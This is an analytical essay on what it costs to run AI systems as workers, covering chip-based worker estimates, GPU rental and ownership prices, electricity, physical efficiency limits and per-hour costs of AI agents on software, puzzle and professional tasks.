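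None of these systems can yet do everything a person can. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. This fits Sanders' expectation that early AI would be uneven. The missing abilities might also need much more computing power than the existing ones. But the evidence supports Christiano's narrower point that a brain-based figure of 10^20 is a poor guide to the computing power a task requires, because it has been wrong by a factor of a million or more on many of the tasks where anyone can check.

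### How many workers a stock of chips could run

Several researchers have estimated how many human-equivalent workers the available chips could support. The simplest method starts with the chips that trained a model. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, so the computing power needed to train it on one token could generate about three.

The useful computing power that trained Reflection AI's Beam, for example, could have generated about 71 trillion tokens over the same 21.9 days, enough to run 377,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. That is 0.0047 petaflops per copy, which matches the simple formula. The real number of copies would be much smaller, because chips usually achieve a lower share of their peak when generating text than when training. The company could run more copies by renting more chips, which it could afford if each copy earned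 more than it cost to run.

Epoch AI used a different method to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI could run in 2025. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for running models. From that hardware and from ChatGPT's message counts, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converted tokens into work in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers.
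- GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two gave an estimate of about 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. It also assumes an eight-hour working day. Because the chips run around the clock, 7 million workers are equivalent to about 2.3 million working continuously, each with about 0.2 petaflops of peak 16-bit speed.

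Estimates based on the brain's computing power give far fewer workers. OpenAI's chips could perform about 10^25 useful operations a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. At one petaflop per brain, that is enough for about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger.) At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lowest figure for the brain, all the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 would have supported one worker.

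Milkweed used prices to estimate the computing power needed for an hour of work. On software tasks that models could complete, $80 of AI use replaced about 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 per hour of human work, which would rent an H100 for half an hour. At that rate, 4 million H100s could do the work of 8 million people. The method treats everything the customer pays as a hardware cost, so it probably overstates the hardware needed. Strange Loop Canon assumed one H100 per AGI and calculated that electricity supplies might support about 40 million H100s by 2030.

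Dean forecast that in early 2027 a leading AI company would use the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to run 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought. That is 1.3 petaflops per copy, or 0.07 petaflops for each person's worth of thinking. But Dean calculated the number of copies from memory speed and did not check whether the chips could do the arithmetic fast enough. A model with the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters would need 4.6 petaflops per copy at that speed, and the chips could provide at most 2.7, even at 8 bits. The forecast would therefore need 4-bit arithmetic at very high utilisation, a smaller model or fewer copies. Dean expected a model with only 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, which the chips could handle.

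The most recent estimate covers all the AI chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 through 2027. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated the number of chips from forecasts of memory production, multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run, and got about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the most capable models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents. If each chip runs 57.5 DeepSeek agents, as in the AgentPerf test, the estimate implies about 33 million GB300s, each running between one and five agents on the most capable models.

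| Estimate | Workers or agents, running non-stop | Peak petaflops each |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 2.3 million | 0.2 (16-bit) |
| Milkweed, 4 million H100s | 8 million | 0.5 (16-bit) |
| Strange Loop Canon, by 2030 | 40 million | 1 (16-bit, assumed) |
| Dean, one company in early 2027 | 300,000, at 20 times human speed | 1.3 (16-bit) |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 0.26 (4-bit) |
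| Li and Bye, most capable models | 33–171 million | 3–15 (4-bit) |

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and Milkweed's both measure completed work, because they start from tasks that models finished and that people had also timed. Li and Bye count running agents, whether or not their work is any good. An agent that runs all week provides 168 hours, about four times a full-time job, so 33 to 171 million agents would match the working hours of 140 to 700 million employees. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person and succeeds half the time, an hour of its time replaces about five hours of human work. If it works at human speed and fails nine times out of ten, replacing one hour of human work takes about ten hours of agent time, and the 3 to 15 petaflops per agent become 30 to 150 per human-equivalent worker.

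## What a petaflop-hour costs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023 that one useful petaflop would cost $2.50 an hour. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that petaflop cost roughly $5 to $12 an hour on rented NVIDIA chips in the second half of 2026, and $2 to $3 for a large company that owned its chips. Renting cost more mostly because AI companies wanted more chips than the cloud providers had.

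### Renting

The same chip rents at very different prices. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) listed H100s from $1.49 an hour on a marketplace to $6.98 on Microsoft's cloud. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the middle of that month, the median advertised price was $3.53, while customers of neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) paid $2.74 on average.

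The prices people paid are a better guide than advertised prices. Most chips are rented under private contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and advertised prices often lag behind the prices in those contracts.

NVIDIA's newer chips cost more per hour but do more arithmetic. The B200 is the H100's successor, the B300 is an improved B200, and the GB300 is a version of the B300 that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. In August 2026, the median posted price of a B200 was $6.22 an hour, according to figures that Akash Network, a seller of computing power, took from an index of 69 providers. By 28 November it had risen to $9.52, and the B300's price was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

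These November figures are "implied" prices and may not match what customers paid, but other evidence is consistent with them. Spheron, a cloud company, was charging $10.17 for a B200 in mid-November. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents had risen 120% since January. The January price was just under $5, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), so a 120% rise would bring it to nearly $11.

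The table converts these rents into prices per petaflop-hour. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200's peak speed as 9 petaflops at 4 bits. Its peak speed at 16 bits is a quarter of that. The last column uses the lowest precision for which each chip has a faster mode, which is 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for the others.

| Chip and source of the price | Rent per hour | Per peak petaflop-hour, 16-bit | Per useful petaflop-hour, 16-bit at 40% | Per peak petaflop-hour, fewest bits |
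|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, October | $2.74 | $2.77 | $6.92 | $1.38 |
| B200, posted prices, August | $6.22 | $2.76 | $6.91 | $0.69 |
| B200, implied price, November | $9.52 | $4.23 | $10.58 | $1.06 |
| B300, implied price, November | $10.85 | $4.82 | $12.06 | $0.80 |
| GB300, SemiAnalysis' retail rate | $5.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $0.33 |

The GB300 rate comes from a SemiAnalysis cost model and is less than half the November price of the very similar B300. A customer might get that rate with a long contract, but not when renting chips at short notice.

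At 20% utilisation, which is closer to what Yuan and Long estimate for large clusters that generate text, every figure in the fourth column would double. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would halve them. An H100 at 8 bits and 50% utilisation delivers a useful petaflop for $2.77 an hour, close to the price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

Google rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs, but they probably don't change the cost of a petaflop-hour much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that the TPU v4 was essentially half of an A100, with nearly the same efficiency, and SemiAnalysis reports that Google's seventh-generation TPU has improved about as much as NVIDIA's recent chips.

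### From $4.76 to $1.70 and back up

CoreWeave charged $4.76 an hour for an H100 in May 2023. One-year H100 contracts cost less, at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of that year, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' $2.50 was a little below that range, which is reasonable for an enormous order.

Prices then fell for about two years as supply grew. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines on-demand and contract prices, dropped from $5.78 in early 2024 to $3.91 at the end of that year and $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contract prices were lowest in October 2025, at about $1.70.

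The one-year price rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling because newer chips could do the same work more cheaply. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks the result against actual transactions. The firm has a stake in the market because it also helps AI companies find chips to rent, but two other data companies found increases too. Silicon Data recorded a rise from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, and Ornn Data recorded a 35% rise between January and the autumn.

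The composite index hardly moved during the same months, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, because companies that rent out chips on demand seldom change their prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, a shortage that posted prices did not reflect.

SemiAnalysis attributes the extra demand mainly to AI agents, image and video generators, and models that anyone can download. Supply also tightened because memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled purchases. Some customers renewed contracts for two- or three-year-old H100s at the original price.

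Customers may not pay less to run an AGI even if computation becomes cheaper to produce. If AI becomes more useful, people will bid more for the chips that run it. A company that can earn $50 from an hour of a chip's time will outbid one that can earn $5, whatever the chip cost to make.

### Owning

An owner pays for the chip, the money tied up in it, the building and the electricity. IntuitionLabs found prices between $3 million and $6.5 million for a rack of 72 GB300s. At $4 million, each chip costs about $55,600, including its share of the rack.

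Suppose the owner borrows that sum at 10% a year and repays it in equal instalments over five years. The annual payment is

**price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. That comes to $14,655 a year, or $1.67 for every hour in the year. Without interest it would be $1.27.

The other costs are harder to pin down. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. If so, the total is $1.67 ÷ 0.6, or about $2.80 an hour:

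- $1.67 for the server, including interest;
- $0.28 for electricity, at 2.12 kilowatts and 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour;
- about $0.83 for the building, cooling, networks and staff.

SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $2.31 per chip-hour for one of the largest cloud companies, which presumably pay less for their racks. A third estimate, derived from Epoch AI's figures, is about $2. Epoch AI calculates that a data centre filled with GB200s, the previous model, costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt its computers can draw. The conversion to chip-hours assumes SemiAnalysis's figure of about 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts.

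A GB300 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5 petaflops, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about one useful petaflop. A useful petaflop-hour therefore costs the same as an hour of running the chip, about $2 to $2.80. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' $2.50 falls within this range, so by late 2026 newer chips had made their price realistic for an owner.

The $2.80 depends heavily on how long the chips last. Replacing the rack after three years would raise it to about $3.70, while using the rack for a sixth year would lower it to about $2.60. Accountants have argued over which lifespan to assume, and the recent shortage favours the longer one. According to Asianet Newsable, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every NVIDIA chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined steadily to nothing over six years.

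The owner also has to keep the chips busy. A rack that is idle a third of the time costs 50% more per productive hour. The risk of idle time and the cloud company's profit partly explain why SemiAnalysis' retail rate for a GB300 is more than twice the cost of owning one.

### Electricity

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an H100's electricity costs 10 cents an hour, multiplying 1.4 kilowatts by 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1.4 kilowatt figure is well supported. Epoch AI finds that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and an H100 is rated at 700 watts. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives a slightly higher figure of 1.66 kilowatts per GPU, based on the power draw of a server with eight H100s at full load plus 30% for cooling and other overheads.

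The price of electricity is less certain. CloudRift assumes 13.41 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average for commercial customers in the United States in November 2025, which brings the cost to 22 cents an hour per H100. A data centre that uses as much power as a city can usually negotiate a lower rate, so the true cost is probably between 10 and 22 cents. For a million H100s, that is $100,000 to $220,000 an hour.

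Utilisation requires a bigger correction. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a million useful petaflops would take about 2.5 million H100s, not the million that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Electricity for the 2.5 million would cost $250,000 to $560,000 an hour. A million GB300s could do the same work with 2.12 gigawatts, at $150,000 to $280,000 an hour. Better chips have roughly cancelled out the error, and $100,000 an hour remains a fair estimate to within a factor of three.

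Electricity accounts for just 15 to 28 cents of the $2.31 that a GB300 costs its owner each hour. It would become the main expense only if chips became about ten times cheaper and used as much power as before.

### Placing an order for a million chips

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for a single system was 100,000 to 1,000,000 H100s, more than anyone could have bought in May 2023. According to Epoch AI, the first site to reach 100,000 was Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in September 2024. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then.

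Epoch AI estimates the size of each site from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts in H100 equivalents, which for most chips means their 8-bit speed divided by an H100's. These were the largest sites in late November 2026, from Epoch AI:

| Data centre | Main user or owner | H100 equivalents | Power for computers, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
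| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives approximate power figures for individual sites. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could deliver about 1.2 million useful petaflops at 8 bits or 580,000 at 16. If 8-bit arithmetic is good enough, it could just run one AGI at the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range, or twelve at the bottom. If 16 bits are needed, it would have about half the computing power required for one at the top of the range, but could run six at the bottom.

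Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100 equivalents by late 2025. Under this estimate of the brain's computing power, all of them together could have run only 15 to 150 AGIs if each supplied one useful petaflop, so AGI would have been scarce in 2025 at any price.

Nobody could rent this much computing power at the prices in the first table. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to get even 64 H100s. Half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The largest deals it tracks are for 50 to 100 megawatts or more (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) and usually last four or five years. At one useful petaflop per chip, 100,000 petaflops would take two to four such deals, and a million would take 20 to 40.

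The racks alone for a million GB300s would cost about $56 billion, and the chips would need about a tenth of the 20.4 gigawatts available to all 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers. An order that large would worsen the shortage and raise the price of memory, servers and perhaps electricity. A buyer willing to wait several years could pay close to the cost of ownership, but one who wanted the chips now would have to outbid the companies already using them, so even the November price of $10.85 would be too low.

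This problem should shrink if construction goes to plan. Epoch AI projects that two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion, will each reach at least about 3.5 million H100 equivalents around the start of 2028. A million-chip order would still be large, but it would no longer exceed the capacity of every existing site.

### How much cheaper computing could get

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a 10- to 100-fold improvement in operations per dollar by the early 2040s. They based this on the step from the A100 to the H100, which gave customers 2.1 times as many operations per dollar in about three years. That is about 27% a year, nearly the same as the long-run trend for such chips. Fifteen more years at that pace would bring a 38-fold improvement, and they put a wide range around that figure.

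They thought the pace would be hard to keep up. The H100 system was 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, and they divided the gain into three parts:

- about 50% more transistors in the same area, although TSMC, which makes most AI chips, was forecasting smaller increases for its next two generations;
- a clock about 40% faster, although chip clocks have been stuck between 1 and 5 billion ticks a second since the mid-2000s;
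- about 50% more operations per transistor on each tick, which comes from better design.

They had the most hope for reducing the number of transistors needed per operation. An H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do in one clock cycle, which seems to leave room for savings. If designers kept gaining 50% every three years, they would improve this number about sevenfold in fifteen years. The price of a transistor had risen slightly between the two chips, so it offered no savings.

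Whether computing has followed the trend since 2023 depends on which prices one compares. At 27% a year, it should have become about 2.3 times cheaper by November 2026. But CoreWeave's H100 cost $4.81 per peak 16-bit petaflop-hour in May 2023, and a B300 cost $4.82 in November 2026, so a customer renting the newest chip at short notice paid about the same for each petaflop-hour. SemiAnalysis' $5 hourly rate for the GB300, however, makes a petaflop-hour 2.4 times cheaper than CoreWeave's 2023 price, very close to the expected improvement.

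The cost of ownership gives a clearer picture of the technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that owning and powering an H100 cost at least $1 an hour, or $1.01 per peak 16-bit petaflop-hour. The GB300 costs $2.31 an hour, or 92 cents per petaflop-hour, even though that figure covers more of the costs. At the lowest precision each chip can usefully handle, the cost per petaflop-hour fell from 51 cents on the H100 to 15 cents on the GB300, a 3.3-fold drop.

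Most of the progress has therefore come from using fewer bits per number, and the same is true of energy. Per watt of rated chip power, the GB300 is only about 26% faster than the H100 at 16 bits, but it is 3.8 times as fast when it uses 4 bits and the H100 uses 8. Any system that works well at low precision benefits from this saving. The saving can't keep growing for long, because only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1.

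A price per petaflop also doesn't reflect improvements in memory and in the links between chips. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA's current generation generates 30 times as many tokens per second on advanced models as the previous generation did a year earlier, far more than faster arithmetic can explain. But Epoch AI finds that memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, so cheaper arithmetic now lowers the total by less.

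Forecasters expect prices to rise in the short run. Akash Network suggests rents on newer chips could rise 10% to 20% in 2027. SemiAnalysis argued in spring 2026 that further increases were more likely than a fall, since customers who got five to ten times their money back from AI tools could afford to pay more for chips. Among the things it said could prove it wrong was the large number of GB300s due to enter service during the year.

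In the long run the limits are physical, and the hardest is energy. A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. At room temperature, lowering that voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current through the switch by at most a factor of ten. The 60 millivolts is the heat energy of the electrons, kT, divided by their charge and multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Changing the material or shape of an ordinary transistor cannot improve on this limit.

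If the current has to be 100,000 times smaller when the switch is off, the voltage must swing by at least 300 millivolts. The energy needed to flip a switch of a given size rises with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at roughly 750 millivolts, so lowering the voltage to 300 would cut that energy by a factor of about six but make the chip much slower.

Thermodynamics would permit far greater energy efficiency. At full speed, a GB300 and its share of the data centre use about 8.5 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing 16 bits at room temperature requires only about 5 × 10^-20 joules, some 18 million times less. Getting near that limit would require replacing the transistor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one of whom did doctoral research on such replacements, say researchers are aiming for a twofold improvement with the candidates now in laboratories. They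 give less than a 1% chance that switches will become 100,000 times more efficient within twenty years.

Even if electricity were free, waste heat would limit how many AGIs could run on 2023 chips. One estimate is that a system with the brain's computing power would draw about a gigawatt on those chips. A hundred million such systems would release 10^17 watts of heat, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and make the planet uninhabitable.

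A tenfold improvement by the early 2040s looks achievable, because ending the shortage could by itself cut rents to half or a quarter of their late-2026 level. A hundredfold improvement, from $2.50 to 2.5 cents per useful petaflop-hour, would require chip designers to keep finding savings after they had run out of bits to remove. At that price, $25 an hour would buy 1,000 petaflops, 1% of the minimum that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain needs.

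## What AI work costs per hour in practice

Companies usually pay for AI by the token or by subscription rather than by the petaflop-hour. Dividing the bill by the number of hours a person would have taken to do the same work gives the cost per human-equivalent hour, regardless of how much arithmetic the AI performed. For most tasks, this cost ranges from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, though in one famous case it reached tens of thousands.

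### Why cost climbs near the limit of a model's ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, pays skilled people to do software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks at which the agent has a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agents usually work several times faster than people.

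In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need for it. If running the agent costs $26 and a person would need two hours, the hourly cost is $13. This is the cost per human-equivalent hour, except that it doesn't account for failed attempts.

Ord took the costs from a METR chart that plots the length of task an agent can manage against the money spent running it. Both axes rise in factors of ten, so each hourly rate appears as a straight line. The line that just touches an agent's curve shows its lowest hourly rate, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond that point, each extra dollar adds less to the length of task the agent can manage.

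| Worker | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | about $120 | about $120 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 also reached 40 cents an hour at its most economical task length. A person's hourly rate hardly changes with task length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

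GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Ord treats a model as saturated when lengthening the tasks it can handle by 1% costs 10% more. METR runs agents past this point to find out the best they can do at any price.

METR (2026) offers an explanation for the diminishing returns. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it finds them early and cheaply, and further spending mostly goes to searching for improvements it can't find. A person starts more slowly but can keep finding new kinds.

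Failures raise the costs near the limit further. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so o3's $350 becomes $700 for each hour of work it completes. Trying again doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third.

### Whether newer models cost more per hour

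Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they are, the first model able to do a month of work will cost far more than the person it could replace, and employers will have to wait for the price to fall.

By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2026 that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive models, and that capping an agent's spending barely slowed the growth of time horizons.

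Both can be right about how one model behaves. At Ord's saturation point, spending ten times as much would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by at most about 26%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a 26% gain equals a little over two months of progress. A spending cap that removes only this wasteful spending therefore delays each milestone by about that long. A tighter cap causes a longer delay, but time horizons keep doubling at the same rate unless each new model costs a larger multiple of the human wage to run than the last.

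The disagreement is over whether that multiple is growing. Ord's evidence that it is growing is weak. He compared only a few models and did not plot their costs against their release dates. The most expensive were OpenAI's, and METR seems to have estimated their prices from those of an earlier model. Ord suspected that their true costs were several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, although the models with longer horizons still used more tokens.

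Most successful work also happens well below the limit. In METR's tests up to early 2025, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer at $144 an hour would have charged. The evidence therefore favours Redwood's conclusion about the trend, but Ord's figures are still a good guide to what a customer pays for the hardest tasks a given model can do.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

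In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for AI models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each. In a larger run on the same puzzles, it scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and 13.8 minutes per puzzle.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, did not at first publish a cost for the larger run. Readers estimated it from details that Willison (2024) highlighted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. A small run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each, and the large configuration used roughly 172 times as much computing. That implies about $2,900 per puzzle, and a figure of $2,000 to $3,000 became widely known.

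At $2,000 to $3,000 per 13-minute puzzle, o3 cost $9,200 to $13,800 per clock hour. If a person takes about four minutes to solve one of these puzzles, o3 cost $30,000 to $45,000 per human-equivalent hour. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, or $75 an hour at four minutes each.

ARC Prize has since changed its cost estimate twice, although the number of tokens stayed the same. OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that took the test, so ARC Prize had to use the prices of other models. The table applies each price to the 57 million tokens that o3 used per puzzle in the larger run.

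| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle | Cost per clock hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $3,400 | $15,000 | $51,000 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $34,000 | $149,000 | $510,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 | $20,000 | $68,000 |

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported the March increase as one from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. OpenAI's computers had done the same work in both cases, and the tenfold difference came entirely from ARC Prize's choice of price list.

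At the December 2025 price, the larger run cost $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Ord found a less extreme version of the same pattern in software tasks.

In the foundation's tests in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 a puzzle, about 1/390 of o3's cost. That is $175 per human-equivalent hour, still more than twice what ARC Prize paid people.

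Costs were high again on a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. In early 2026 the best score was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had essentially mastered the test, at a cost of $26,098 for the standard run, according to R&D World. A second run, with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context, cost $18,817. In that run Astra used about half as many moves per level as the median person. These totals cover the whole test, so they can't be compared with o3's cost for a single puzzle.

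### Agents that work for days

A single agent's tokens cost a few dollars an hour. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* lists GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The research agents that Milkweed described each read 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in eight hours. At GPT-5's prices, each agent's tokens cost $41, or about $5.20 an hour. If 85% of the reading came from stored context and the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for it, the cost would fall to about $1.70 an hour.

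In 2026, METR tested six stronger models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, or $83 per clock hour at both maximums. The agents spent 70–90% of the money on GPU time for experiments, so the tokens cost roughly $8 to $25 an hour.

To convert this into human-equivalent hours, METR asked two experienced contestants how long their own improvements had taken. It estimated that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that work would cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, equivalent to 24 hours of human work. If it used its whole $10,000 budget, it cost about $420 per human-equivalent hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, which works out to $625 an hour on the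 same assumption. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain was good enough to accept, which would raise its cost to nearly $700 an hour.

On smaller budgets, the same agents made more progress than a person for the same money. METR calls the budget at which the two make equal progress the agent's expenditure horizon, which was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above that budget, a person made more progress. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any budget.

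These results depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents ran many unnecessary experiments because they always had 32 GPUs available. The human contestants mostly experimented on a single chip and reported spending $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which may do better.

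Teams multiply the hourly bill by the number of agents. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that a team of agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced in October that its agents had spent 24 days on a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. At METR's $8 to $25 an hour for tokens, a team of 50 agents working continuously would cost:

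- $110,000 to $330,000 for 11 days;
- $240,000 to $720,000 for 24 days.

These estimates are based on another project's token bills, and the actual teams may have used many more tokens per agent. But a mathematician paid $150 an hour costs $300,000 a year. If either project would have taken several person-years, the agents could have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and still been much cheaper than people.

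### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

In 2026, some companies reported spending more on AI than on the people using it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, said that for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes similar cases, including heavy users with token bills above $150,000 a month and a Stockholm engineer who probably spends more than his salary on Claude. Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

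Whether the work was expensive depends on how much human work it replaced. A bill of $150,000 a month is about $205 an hour, enough to run eight agents around the clock at $25 an hour each. They would work about 5,800 hours a month, about as much as 35 full-time employees. If each agent hour replaces one hour of human work, the cost is about $25 per human-equivalent hour. If the agents achieve only what the engineer could have done alone in a month, it is about $900.

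Most developers spend far less. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of a typical developer's spending from $6 to $13 per active day. The higher figure is about $1.60 per hour of an eight-hour day. By contrast, one four-person company spent $113,000 on AI in a month, or about $170 per employee per hour worked. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said he would be alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens, which is $125 per working hour. NVIDIA profits when companies buy more computing, so his figure is not a neutral benchmark.

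Catanzaro's comparison is also unusual because his team helps build NVIDIA's own AI models, and developing models takes a lot of computing for experiments, as METR's tests showed. A team like this would have a large computing bill even if people wrote all of its code. Uber's overspending shows that managers underestimated how much their engineers would use AI, but we can infer little from it about what each hour of work cost.

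None of these bills comes with a count of the human hours the AI replaced. Tom's Hardware mentions a February study in which more than 80% of companies using AI saw no productivity benefit. Even if such a company spends little on tokens, it gets nothing measurable in return, so its cost per human-equivalent hour has no upper limit.

### Checking the work and redoing failures

Human checking can cost hundreds of times more than the AI. *GDPval* (2025), a study using OpenAI's test of professional work, compares models with experienced experts on 220 tasks, such as preparing legal documents and financial forecasts. The experts took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 per task, or about $54 an hour. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, at 76 cents per task or 11 cents per human-equivalent hour.

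But an expert needed 109 minutes, costing $86, to judge whether GPT-5's work was good enough. Graders preferred it to the human expert's in only 39% of cases. Suppose the expert tries GPT-5 once, checks the result, and does the whole task over if it isn't better than a human's. The average cost is

$0.76 + $86 + (0.61 × $361) = about $307 per task.

That is $46 per human-equivalent hour, a saving of about 15% instead of 99.8%. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the cost falls to about $33 an hour. GPT-4o, an older model, was over 5,000 times cheaper than an expert before counting the cost of checking, but it won only 12.5% of comparisons, so using it once and then fixing the failures cost more than not using it.

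The calculation is unfavorable to the models in two ways. It assumes that every result graders liked less than the human version is completely redone, although the most common description of GPT-5's losing work was that it was acceptable but weaker. *GDPval* also leaves out the cost of managers checking people's work. But it favors the models by leaving out the cost of serious mistakes, and about 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic in real use.

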